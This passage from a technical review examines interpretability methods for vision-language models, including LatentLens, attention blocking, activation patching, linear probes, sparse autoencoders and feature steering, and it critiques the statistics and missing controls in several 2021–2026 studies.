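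To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves. They and GPT-5 agreed in 84.4% of them. Cohen's $\kappa$ corrects this for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance, here about 51%:

$$\kappa=\frac{0.844-0.51}{1-0.51}\approx0.68$$

That is decent agreement, and it supports using GPT-5 in place of people, but it doesn't make the pass rule stricter, because the people applied the same lenient rule.

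### Early image tokens resemble text from the middle layers

LatentLens can match an image token at one layer with a word vector from another. The nearest neighbours of image tokens at the input tend to come from the middle of the language model, often layer 8 or 16, and not from the input as one would expect. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap, and they also found it in all six existing models.

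Their explanation is that the image encoder and the MLP have already done for image tokens the kind of processing that the early language layers do for words. A word's input vector is the same in every sentence, and the first few layers adapt it to its context. In the nine trained models, the cosine between a word's current vector and its input vector often falls below 0.4 by layer 4. For image tokens, it often stays above 0.8 through the middle layers. This also helps explain the embedding lens's poor results, since it compares image tokens with words' input vectors, which don't yet reflect context.

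The exact layer numbers are less reliable. When Qwen2 is combined with SigLIP, the text vectors nearest to an image token come from layer 16, whatever layer the token is taken from. This might be because layer-16 text vectors lie close to many vectors of any kind. Krojer and colleagues found no systematic sign that a few extreme coordinates dominate the cosine similarity, but subtracting each layer's average vector before the comparison would test this explanation more directly.

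### What a score of 68% means

The nearest-neighbour search has no minimum similarity, so it always returns a label, however poor the best match is. In several of the trained models, the best matches at layer 16 have cosine similarities that cluster around 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4.

Requiring only one match among five words adds to this. If each word had a 20% chance of fitting a picture by accident, and the five were independent, at least one would fit $1-0.8^5\approx67\%$ of the time. The real figure is probably lower because the five words are often near-synonyms. But the most frequent abstract matches, "foreground", "background" and "backdrop", suit almost any photograph. About 65–75% of matching words are concrete, but Krojer and colleagues don't say how many tokens passed only because of abstract or global words.

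The comparison between lenses is also uneven. LatentLens draws on words from photograph captions, and the researchers completed any fragments into whole words. The other two lenses draw on the entire vocabulary, including pieces of computer code and foreign-language fragments. A random caption word is far more likely to fit a photograph than a random vocabulary entry. Restricting the other lenses to entries that occur in the captions would show how much of LatentLens's lead comes from its word list. A fixed list also lacks words for anything the captions never mention, whereas learned features come from the model's activations.

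Krojer and colleagues report no control with random vectors, and none in which the judge sees one picture's words beside a different picture. Two of their other experiments partly make up for these missing controls. Both use the combination of OLMo and CLIP, which scores 72.3% when trained normally.

| Training of the MLP between encoder and language model | Tokens counted as interpretable |
|---|---|
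| 100 of 12,000 steps on captions | 11.7% |
| Full training on captions | 72.3% |
| Training to answer only "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object is | 38.1% |

The first row shows that caption words and a lenient judge alone don't produce a high score. But a barely trained connector may send every patch to the same few odd words, so 11.7% isn't the rate for randomly drawn caption words. The last row is more troubling because that model scored 38% with words that convey very little about the individual patch. None of its top-five words overlapped with those of the normal model, and the ones that passed were a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside", though "upper" may be a fair reading of a model that learned to tell top from bottom. The normal model's 34-point lead over this one is better evidence of specific content than its 72% score.

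When the researchers retrained the same model with a different random seed, the share of interpretable tokens hardly changed, but on average only 2.5 of the top five words stayed the same. The replacements were usually similar concepts, so a label like "clocks" is best read as indicating a group of related meanings.

Readability also doesn't predict how well a model describes pictures. Models with the DINOv2 encoder, which learned without text, have image tokens about as readable as the others, but their captions scored about 4.4 out of 10 compared with 6.8. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether the words they find affect the output. They tried deleting readable and unreadable tokens but considered the results too preliminary to report.

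### Removing an object's tokens

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues ran a related ablation on LLaVA-1.5. They chose simple photographs with one object of interest that covered about 2–4% of the picture. They kept only photographs in which LLaVA could name the object, but not when noise covered it. They then replaced selected image tokens with an average image token before the language model processed them. The table shows how often a correct answer became wrong in three tests: describing the picture, confirming that the object is there, and answering a question such as "What is on the bed?"

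| Tokens replaced (average number in the first two tests) | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's own tokens (12.6) | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object's tokens and their neighbours (33.4) | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Object's tokens and two rings of neighbours (60) | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| Tokens with unusually long vectors (3.1) | 5.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Replacing 40 random tokens, or the 40 that a gradient method ranked highest, did less damage than replacing the object's tokens and their neighbours. So most of the information about the object is at or near its location in the image. Because the neighbours matter a great deal, a map drawn exactly along the object's outline would miss some of that information.

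The LLaVA figures in the first two columns may be based on only about 39 pictures, although the filtered dataset has 4,318. Every one of those figures is a multiple of 1/39, which would otherwise be an odd coincidence. With 39 pictures, the margin of error on 71.8% would be about 14 percentage points either way. The contrast with the long-vector tokens would still hold, and a second model, LLaVA-Phi, shows the same pattern.

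Neo and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the image positions. They found that object names became more common in later layers, although the language model was never trained to predict words there, and they describe this as the model refining image tokens toward words. The LatentLens results suggest a smaller change. If a caption word already matches the token at the input, much of the token's content may be there from the start, and the name may appear later partly because the vector has moved into a range that the output matrix can decode. The ablation can't distinguish between these interpretations because it removes the whole token before any names appear.

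### Blocking attention and swapping states

Information moves from an image token to the answer only through attention. To find the route, researchers can block a connection by setting its attention score to $-\infty$ before the softmax, which makes its weight zero and redistributes that weight among the remaining tokens. If blocking the path from image tokens to question tokens in some layers makes the right answer much less probable, that path carried useful information.

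In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) blocked attention in four LLaVA models, using six types of question that the models had answered correctly. They measured the relative change in the answer's probability, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 counts as −75%. They concluded that lower layers copy general information about the picture into the question tokens, middle layers add details about the objects the question asks about, and higher layers pass the combined result from the question tokens to the last token, where the answer appears. Neo and colleagues also blocked attention in LLaVA, but found that information passes directly from the object's tokens to the last token in middle to late layers.

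Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, argue that both routes exist and that blocking is a poor way to find out which a model normally uses. They applied activation patching to Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5. They took two runs with the same question but different pictures, and replaced the question tokens' states at every layer of the first run with those from the second. The image tokens then held information about the first picture and the question tokens held information about the second, so the answer showed which source the model used.

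| Qwen3-VL-4B | Answer follows the question tokens | Accuracy change, image → last token blocked | Accuracy change, image → question tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object, drawn shapes | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naming an object, photographs | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relation between two objects, drawn shapes | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relation between two objects, photographs | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
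| Position of an object, drawn shapes | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Position of an object, photographs | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

When Qwen names an object in a photograph, its answer almost always depends on the image tokens. Yet stopping the last token from attending to them does not make its answers less accurate. Salazar and colleagues explain this as rerouting, in which the model falls back on the question tokens when it loses direct access to the image tokens. They confirmed that the question tokens contain enough information for this by replacing the photograph with noise and inserting the question tokens' states from the normal run. Qwen still named the object correctly in 81.9% of cases. A probe would find the object's identity in those question tokens, but that would not show that Qwen's normal answer depends on it.

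The case for rerouting is incomplete, though, because the researchers left special tokens, such as those that mark turns in the conversation, out of both the patching and the blocking. They note that visual information could pass through these tokens when they block the path from the question to the last token. The same could happen when they block the path from the image to the last token. If so, the supposedly direct route may sometimes run through special tokens, and Qwen may have rerouted less than it seems.

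The wording of the task also matters. Listing the possible answers in the question shifted object naming in Qwen toward the question tokens. Half of Zhang and colleagues' question types offer two options, such as "wood or metal?", which may partly explain why they found the longer route.

LLaVA itself fits the account less well. Salazar and colleagues report much the same patching pattern in LLaVA, except on questions about position. But when they blocked the path from image to question tokens, its accuracy at naming drawn shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score without a picture. Accuracy shouldn't fall that far if the path is only a fallback. One explanation is that the question tokens supply general information, such as the fact that the picture shows a single shape. Patching between two such pictures wouldn't change that information, so it wouldn't show that the information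 matters.

### Information that a probe can read but the model does not use

In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B drawings of five labelled nodes joined by arrows. They trained linear probes to read properties such as a node's shape or an arrow's direction from single tokens. They then replaced the tokens that the probes could read with an average vector and compared the damage with that from replacing the same number of random tokens.

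At the image positions, the probes' accuracy changed only slightly from the first layer of the language model to the last, but the effect of the replacement shrank to nothing. On questions about a node's shape, the replacement lowered accuracy by 52.0 points more than the random control at layer 0, 10.4 points more at layer 18 and no more at layer 35. By then the information had probably moved to the question tokens, because probes on those tokens improved sharply at the words that name the node. "This token represents a pentagon" could therefore be true at all three layers, but it would help explain the answer mainly at layer 0.

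Yoshida and colleagues focus more on questions the model fails. Qwen correctly identified the direction of an arrow 53.9% of the time and whether a path existed over several arrows 55.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They report that probes could still decode both properties, and suggest that the model's difficulty is in using the information.

"Readable" is a weak standard here, because a probe only has to beat chance and each layer's score comes from the best position in the image. Each test set for arrow direction has 200 drawings. With 200 independent positions and no information about direction, the best position would reach about 60% by luck. The actual figure is lower because neighbouring positions aren't independent and the probe could also answer that the arrow was missing, but a score slightly above 50% is still weak evidence. The probes for arrows in the image encoder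 stayed near the threshold throughout. The replacement test is also uninformative, since a model already performing at chance has almost no accuracy to lose. The study therefore gives little evidence that arrow direction is readable or that the model uses it.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many wrong answers occur because a model doesn't use information it has encoded. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. Their probe builds on the logit lens, which always ranks some word first. To avoid this problem, the probe scores the correct word by the share of competing words that rank below it at the object's tokens. If "red" ranks above eight of ten other colours, it scores 0.8, even if it is far down the full list. A simple classifier combines the scores from all layers,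 and a second probe checks that the object itself is detectable.

The probe found the needed evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since a probe can be fooled, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors in which the evidence was present, $m$ the share in which the probe finds nothing, and $q$ the chance that it finds nothing when the evidence really is absent. The errors without evidence contribute $(1-\mu)q$ to $m$, so

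$$m\ge(1-\mu)\,q \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu\ge1-\frac{m}{q}$$

Nobody can observe $q$ directly, so the published bounds instead use the rate at which the probe finds nothing after the object is made harder to see, for example by blurring. For LLaVA, $m$ is 15.6%, and the published bound of 77.5% implies a rate of about 69%. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

The bound holds only if the probe is at least as likely to find nothing when the evidence is truly absent as when the object is blurred. This condition could plausibly fail. A token that represents a fire engine may rank "red" highly because the two words are associated, even if the model did not register the colour of the fire engine in the image. Blurring can hide the fire engine along with its colour, which removes the association that would cause this false positive. The true $q$ would then be lower than 69% and the bound too high.

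An intervention gives the conclusion some independent support. Increasing attention to the object's region corrected errors about twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it hadn't. Repainting objects in unusual colours would be a good next test, because a blue fire engine would show whether the model is using the colour in the image or the colour usually associated with the words "fire engine".

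## Sparse features that respond to both images and text

The logit lens and LatentLens can only label an image token with words from a list prepared in advance. Researchers can instead learn a set of directions from the model's activations and then work out what each direction means. If a direction is active for both a photograph of a spider and the word "spider", it may represent the concept of a spider and not just the animal's appearance or the word's spelling.

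### Neurons and features that respond to more than photographs

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata et al., 2021) describes single neurons in CLIP, each one coordinate of a layer's output, that come close to being sparse features that respond to both images and text. Neuron 244, in the second-to-last layer of one CLIP image encoder, responds to photos of spiders, photos of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, and the text "spider". The paper compares it with a neuron in the human brain that responds to photos and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. By contrast, Inception v1, an older image classifier, has a neuron that responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawn ones.

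OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons* explains that the text in this experiment was a picture of the word. The experiment therefore shows that photographs, drawings and pictures of writing can activate the same neuron. It doesn't show what happens with a typed word, which goes through CLIP's separate text encoder.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that also accepts images. They trained the autoencoders only on text, but the resulting features also responded to images of the same concepts. This match must come from how Claude represents text and images, since the autoencoders' training objective never involved images. The result alone doesn't show how many features carry over to images or how closely their meanings agree.

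### Why single neurons mix unrelated meanings

Neurons like number 244 are unusual. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) describes a CLIP neuron that fires for objects as different as cellphones and rulers. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores concepts as combinations of neurons, which lets a layer represent more concepts than it has neurons.

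Here is an invented layer with two neurons and three concepts:

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Snow | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Car | −0.8 | −0.6 |

The first neuron activates strongly for both dogs and snow, so neither label alone describes it. The layer can still represent all three concepts as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together. If a picture contained a dog with strength 2 and a car with strength 1, their opposite directions would partly cancel, and the result would look like a dog with strength 1. This arrangement works well only if most concepts are absent from most inputs.

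### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions from many activation vectors, without anyone telling it what the concepts are. Its encoder turns an activation vector $v$ into a longer list of feature activations $\phi(v)$, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat v$:

$$\phi(v)=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\phi(v)+b$$

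$W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are learned matrices, and $b$ is a learned offset. In the simplest version, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(v)=\lVert v-\hat v\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\phi(v)\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature activations, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few features at a time, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

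Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three directions in the table above, uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, and has $b=0$. It receives the activation vector $(2.2, 0.4)$.

| Feature | Direction | Direction · $v$ | After ReLU | Contribution to $\hat v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.0 | 2.0 | (1.6, 1.2) |
| 2 | (0.6, −0.8) | 1.0 | 1.0 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| 3 | (−0.8, −0.6) | −2.0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

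The contributions add up to exactly $(2.2, 0.4)$. The autoencoder supplies only the numbers, so a researcher has to work out what each feature means by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Those inputs all show dogs for feature 1 and snow for feature 2, so the researcher reads the vector as "dog" with strength 2 plus "snow" with strength 1.

With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss for this vector is $0+0.1\times(2+1)=0.3$. Lowering the two activations to 1.95 and 0.95 reduces the loss to $0.005+0.29=0.295$. The penalty therefore makes all the activations a little too small. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, note that TopK autoencoders avoid this shrinkage. They drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest activations. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so complicated inputs can use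 more features than simple ones.

Nothing in either version rewards features that people can understand, or features that the model uses in later layers. Those properties need separate tests.

### Scoring how single-minded a feature is

Pach and colleagues proposed a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a neuron or feature are to one another. They first rescale its activations so that the lowest value over all images becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For images $n$ and $m$, they multiply the rescaled activations $\tilde a_n$ and $\tilde a_m$ to get a weight. They also compute the similarity $s_{nm}$, which is the cosine between the two images' vectors in a separate image encoder, DINOv2. The score is the weighted average of the similarities:

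$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight, although the text calls the result a weighted average. Suppose a feature has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two parrots, 0.5 on a ruler and 0 on a beach, and the similarity is 0.9 between the parrots and 0.1 between either parrot and the ruler. The weighted average is 0.48, and it rises to 0.90 if the feature stops responding to the ruler. The printed formula gives 0.135 before this change and 0.12 after it, so the more selective feature would score lower. The printed formula would also give a score near zero to any feature that is inactive on most images. Since the paper reports scores up to 1.00 for sparse features, the researchers must have used the weighted average.

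The autoencoders were trained on CLIP's vectors for ImageNet photographs. The table gives the highest score of any neuron or feature in the encoder's last layer. Matryoshka autoencoders are a variant in which the first few features must also reconstruct the input on their own.

| Highest score | As many features as neurons | 4 times as many | 64 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own neurons | 0.01 | – | – |
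| BatchTopK | 0.57 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Matryoshka | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The scores in the right-hand column are less impressive than they look, because a larger set of features is more likely to include one with a very high score. The average feature got worse once the autoencoder had more than four times as many features as neurons. The first column is better evidence because it compares equal numbers of features and neurons, and about 90% of the features score higher than the neurons.

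However, the rescaling puts ordinary neurons at a disadvantage. For example, a neuron might have a value of 3 on 100 images of parrots and close to 0 on 9,900 other images, apart from one outlier at −3. After rescaling, the parrots are at 1 and almost everything else is at 0.5. Pairs of parrots then make up only about 0.04% of the total weight, so the score is close to the similarity of two random images, even though the neuron picks out parrots perfectly. A sparse feature that is exactly 0 on the other images would get a high score for picking out the same parrots. The jump from 0.01 to 0.57 therefore partly reflects sparsity.

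A user study supports a more limited use of the score. In each of 1,000 questions, people saw two grids, each showing the 16 images that most strongly activated a different unit, and chose the more focused grid. They agreed with the score 93.5% of the time when the two scores were 0.8 to 0.9 apart, but only 55.7% when they were less than 0.1 apart. Scoring each neuron and feature on its own top 16 images would make the comparison between them fairer.

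When the number of active features per image was cut from 20 to one, the scores rose, but the reconstruction captured only 31.3% of the variance in CLIP's vectors, down from 66.8%. A list of clean, well-named features can therefore leave out much of what the vector contains.

### Steering LLaVA through its image encoder

To test whether the features affect LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers, Pach and colleagues inserted an autoencoder between CLIP and the rest of the model. They set one feature to a chosen value at every image token, decoded the result back into ordinary vectors, and passed these to the rest of LLaVA, leaving the language model unchanged.

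In one example, they showed LLaVA a blank white picture and asked for a short love poem. As they increased a "pencil" feature, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. In another example, they lowered a "knife" feature for a photo of knives and strawberries on a cutting board. LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, but it still described the board and the strawberries.

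They also ran a larger test in which LLaVA described a picture in exactly one word while they steered each of the first 1,000 features in turn, without selecting the ones that worked best. They then used CLIP to compare each word with the 16 images that most strongly activate the corresponding feature.

| Average similarity between word and images | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| White picture, 1,000 features | 0.212 | 0.259 |
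| 1,000 photographs, 10 features | 0.211 | 0.263 |

Correct pairs of class names and images score 0.283 on this scale, and random pairs score 0.185. Steering therefore moves the answer's score about two thirds of the way from its starting point to that of a correct pair. Comparing each steered word with the images for a different feature would be a useful control, because strong steering in any direction might make LLaVA name some common object.

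The experiment shows that LLaVA's language model can turn a direction in the image encoder into the matching word, but not that the feature responds to text, because that encoder receives no text.

### The gap between image vectors and text vectors

OpenAI trained CLIP to give matching images and captions similar vectors, but image vectors occupy one narrow region of the space and text vectors occupy another, so a photo of a dog and the caption "a dog" end up apart. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, confirmed that two images, or two captions, usually have more similar vectors than an image and a caption do.

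The gap causes problems for labelling. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) argue that methods that rebuild an image's vector as a sum of text vectors for concepts can't do so completely, because the two modalities have different geometry. Their method therefore rotates the text vectors and tries to preserve how similar images are to one another, instead of matching each image vector exactly.

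Papadimitriou and colleagues trained autoencoders on both kinds of vector from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, using images and captions from the COCO dataset. For each feature $i$, they computed a modality score, which is the share of its activation that comes from images:

$$\text{modality score}_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

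Here $z_i$ is the feature's activation. A feature with an average activation of 0.09 on images and 0.01 on captions scores 0.9. In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1. With each feature weighted by its average activation, almost all of the weight was on features that respond to only one modality.

The directions of the features give more mixed evidence about shared meanings than this result, which seems to rule them out. The researchers used each direction as a simple classifier for telling image vectors from text vectors. Many of the most active features did this almost perfectly, but a substantial number, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than chance, so their directions hold almost no information about whether the input was an image or text.

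Such a feature can still become active for only one modality because of the autoencoder's cut-off. Suppose the values along a "red" direction run from 0 to 1.1 for images and from 0 to 0.9 for captions, so most values could come from either modality. If the autoencoder keeps the feature only when its value is at least 1, only images will activate it. A label such as "red, in images only" would then describe the cut-off more than the model.

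The results also depend on how common a feature is. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP2 vectors from different random starting points and matched their features as closely as possible. The average similarity was only 0.16 over all 4,096 features but 0.92 for the 512 most active ones, which carry about 99% of the total activation. These include features for "red" and "two women". Rarer features, such as one for yaks, may be meaningful but often don't reappear in another training run.

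### Measuring links between image features and text features

If separate features handle images and text, a concept could still connect the two through a pair of features. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure this with a bridge score:

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{matching pairs}}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\cdot(D_i\cdot D_j)$$

The first factor is large when feature $i$ is active on an image and feature $j$ is active on its caption. The second measures how closely their directions $D_i$ and $D_j$ align. In one example, an image feature for surfboards links to a cluster of text features for related descriptions.

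Each bridge score is one feature pair's contribution to the average similarity between matching images and captions. The autoencoder approximates an image's vector by $\sum_i z_i^{\text{image}}D_i$ and a caption's vector by $\sum_j z_j^{\text{text}}D_j$. Multiplying these out shows that the bridge scores add up to that average similarity, apart from reconstruction error.

The score's weakness is that it doesn't account for how often a feature is active in general. For example, a surfboard feature might have image activations of 2, 2, 0 and 0 across four image–caption pairs. A caption feature for surfing, with activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0, gets an average product of 1. A caption feature with an activation of 1 on every caption gets the same average, although it has nothing to do with surfing. Only the angle between the feature directions can then distinguish the two caption features. Subtracting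 the score that the same features get on randomly mismatched images and captions would remove much of this overlap.

A strong bridge between an image feature and a text feature shows that the two help match images to captions, but they may represent different concepts. If the two features help match surfing photos to surfing captions, for example, the image feature may stand for the shape of the board while the text feature stands for the sport.

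### Do features inside a language model agree across modalities?

The models discussed so far in connection with the gap mostly use separate encoders for an image and its caption, and each encoder outputs its own vector. Two 2026 studies instead examine the middle layers of language models with joint self-attention.

Liao and colleagues trained autoencoders with 114,688 features on four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, treating image patches and caption tokens alike. They found that a standard autoencoder's features were often imprecise on images. For example, a feature for a park bench might also be active on the grass.

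The structured autoencoder first groups the patches of each image into regions, using the model's attention and the distance between patches. It then adds two penalties. One encourages each region to use few features. The other discourages a feature from being active in several regions, by squaring the sum of its strengths. A feature with strength 1 in one region adds 1 to this penalty, while the same feature with strength 1 in two regions adds 4. Using a separate feature for each region would add only 2. Neither penalty applies to text, and no part of the training compares a feature's meaning on images with its meaning on text.

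The researchers then used language models to describe what activates each feature in images and in text, and to judge whether the two descriptions agree. In the table, the standard autoencoder's result is before each arrow and the structured autoencoder's is after it. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Layer | Features described in both modalities | Share of those whose descriptions agree | Agreeing features as a share of all described features |
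|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% → 72.1% | 29.4% → 33.7% | 22.7% → 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0% → 48.2% | 32.7% → 36.6% | 25.2% → 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% → 40.4% | 32.2% → 34.8% | 21.9% → 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6% → 54.9% | 30.8% → 31.9% | 20.2% → 17.5% |

Liao and colleagues emphasise the middle column, where agreement rises by one to four percentage points. But the penalties also turned many features into image-only ones. If the descriptions of most of these features had disagreed, the agreement rate could rise without any single feature becoming more consistent. In three of the four layers, the structured autoencoder has a smaller share of features that agree across modalities.

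The low agreement throughout may be the more important result. Even with the structured autoencoder, about two thirds of the features described in both modalities had different meanings in each. One feature responds to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text, so the label "pug" is correct only for images. Others match, such as a feature for dogs with their tongues out. The true rate of agreement is uncertain because a language model judged it, any score above zero counted as agreement, and there is no figure for how often descriptions from two unrelated features would count as agreeing.

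Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, used a stricter criterion and found far fewer shared features. They examined the first 5,000 of 131,072 features from an existing autoencoder on layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. A larger model, LLaVA-72B, generated up to two descriptions per feature, one from the five images that activated it most and one from the five texts that did. A feature counted as multimodal if its two descriptions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 under both the CLIP and ALIGN text encoders. Otherwise, they assigned it to the modality whose description fitted its data better.

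This gave 2,291 textual features, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones. Multimodal features make up less than 5% of the labelled features, compared with about 20% in Qwen's layer 20. The models, layers and judges all differ, so this gap is weak evidence of a difference between the models themselves. The threshold alone changes the count a lot. Of the 249 features in the threshold comparison, 223 count as multimodal at 0.7, 132 at 0.8 and 23 at 0.9.

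The sorting rule also hides features that respond to both images and text but mean something different in each. A feature that means "pug" in images and "umpire" in text, for example, would fall below the threshold and count as visual or textual. Reporting these features separately would show how often a label fits only a feature's images or only its text.

Even the 132 may be too many, for two reasons. First, LLaVA-72B was given the question and answer when describing the images, and the images when describing the text. If the same examples appeared in both sets, the descriptions could agree because they came from the same material. Second, the text tokens may already contain image information by layer 24. Running the text without its image would show whether the feature responds to the words alone.

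Lanza and colleagues also steered one feature of each type while LLaVA told a story about a person. The multimodal feature seemed to change the story most, and all three had larger effects when the prompt included an image. They tested only three features with a single prompt, so these results only suggest what a proper experiment could test.

### Whether the agreement comes from the model or from the training

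A feature may respond similarly to images and text because of how the model was trained or how the autoencoder was trained. CLIP's training, for example, directly rewards aligning images with text. The autoencoder's training matters more for interpretation, because if its objective requires features to respond similarly to both, finding such features is not evidence about the model.

By this standard, Templeton and colleagues have the clearest case of agreement found in a model, because their autoencoder was trained without images. The autoencoders of Papadimitriou, Liao and Lanza and their colleagues had no loss that compared the modalities, so the agreement they report wasn't imposed directly either, though it is much less common than the word "multimodal" suggests. In Liao's structured version, the objective imposes tidy regions on images, so the small rise in agreement is hard to attribute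 to the model.

Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SAVERA*, took the other route. They connected two separately trained models, the image encoder DINOv2 and the language model Vicuna, through one shared set of sparse features. They point out that sharing the features doesn't guarantee that they mean the same thing for both. So they added a loss that compares each feature's activations on images with its activations on the matching captions:

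$$\frac{\lambda}{q}\sum_k(1-C_{kk})^2$$

$C_{kk}$ is the correlation between the two sets of activations for feature $k$, and $q$ is the number of features compared. The loss is zero only if every feature's activations on images and captions rise and fall together. This suits a captioning system, where the aim is to create a connection. But if one of these features responds to both a photo of a guitar and the word "guitar", that doesn't show whether DINOv2 and Vicuna already represented guitars in a similar way.

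## Naming sparse visual features automatically, and testing the names

An autoencoder can have thousands of features, too many for people to describe one by one, so researchers let a multimodal model write the descriptions. They show it the images that activate a feature most strongly and ask what those images have in common. Kaichen Zhang and colleagues used this approach on LLaVA in 2024. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use it as a baseline for the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, another vision-language model:

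1. Run a large set of images through the encoder and the autoencoder, which gives each feature an activation at every patch.
2. Average each feature's activations over all the patches of an image.
3. For each feature, pick the five images with the highest averages.
4. Mark where the feature is active, either by blacking out all other patches or by laying a green heatmap over the image.
5. Ask the multimodal model for a one-sentence description of the highlighted element.

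The averaging in step 2 affects the names because it favours images in which the feature covers a large area. Gemma 3 uses 4,096 patches per image, so a feature with strength 10 on only four of them averages about 0.01. If the same feature has strength 0.1 on half the patches of another image, it averages 0.05, and that image ranks higher.

### How the top images can mislead

This procedure named one feature "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". The feature seems to represent the branches, but its top images also show birds, and the multimodal model described the most noticeable thing they shared. Ferrando and colleagues call this error contextual bias. Blacking out the inactive patches should reduce it, because that hides the bird.

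However, blacking out patches can also hide the evidence needed to name a feature. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature in CLIP's image encoder that they call "Despair". In their example, the feature is most active at a patch of background floor, but the activation comes from pills spilled elsewhere in the picture. They report that the feature fires only when spilled pills appear with a frowning face. Self-attention has carried this information to the floor patch. A multimodal model shown only that patch might well call the feature "floor".

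### Steering a feature on a blank image

Ferrando and colleagues also name features without any example images. They give the model a plain white image, add the feature's direction to the encoder's vectors, and ask for a description:

$$h_j' = h_j+\alpha\,d_i\quad\text{for every patch }j$$

Here $h_j$ is the vector at patch $j$ in one layer of the encoder, and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The strength $\alpha$ was chosen using 500 features. The rest of the encoder and the language model then run as usual. For the feature in the bird example, the model described a "dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries".

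The white image contains no branches, but the model could still have made them up. Without steering, the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 correctly described a blank image, but the 27-billion-parameter version, which generated the names in the main Gemma experiments, described a bird in flight. Ferrando and colleagues therefore ran two controls. They steered along either a random direction of the same length or another feature's direction, then scored the resulting name against the original feature. They also tried a hybrid method that shows the model the top images while steering the feature.

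They scored each name in four ways. The overlap score is the IoU between the feature's active patches and a segmentation model's outline of whatever the name describes. The next two scores use pictures that an image generator draws from the name. AUROC is the chance that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does, and the other score is the feature's average activation on the generated pictures. The last score is the CLIP similarity between the name and the active parts of the top images. The table covers 1,000 features from a middle layer of Gemma's encoder, with inactive patches blacked out wherever the method uses top images.

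| Source of the name | Overlap (IoU) | AUROC | Activation on generated pictures | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five images | 0.206 | 0.740 | 0.365 | 0.190 |
| Steering on a blank image | 0.204 | 0.691 | 0.353 | 0.186 |
| Hybrid | 0.209 | 0.806 | 0.518 | 0.193 |
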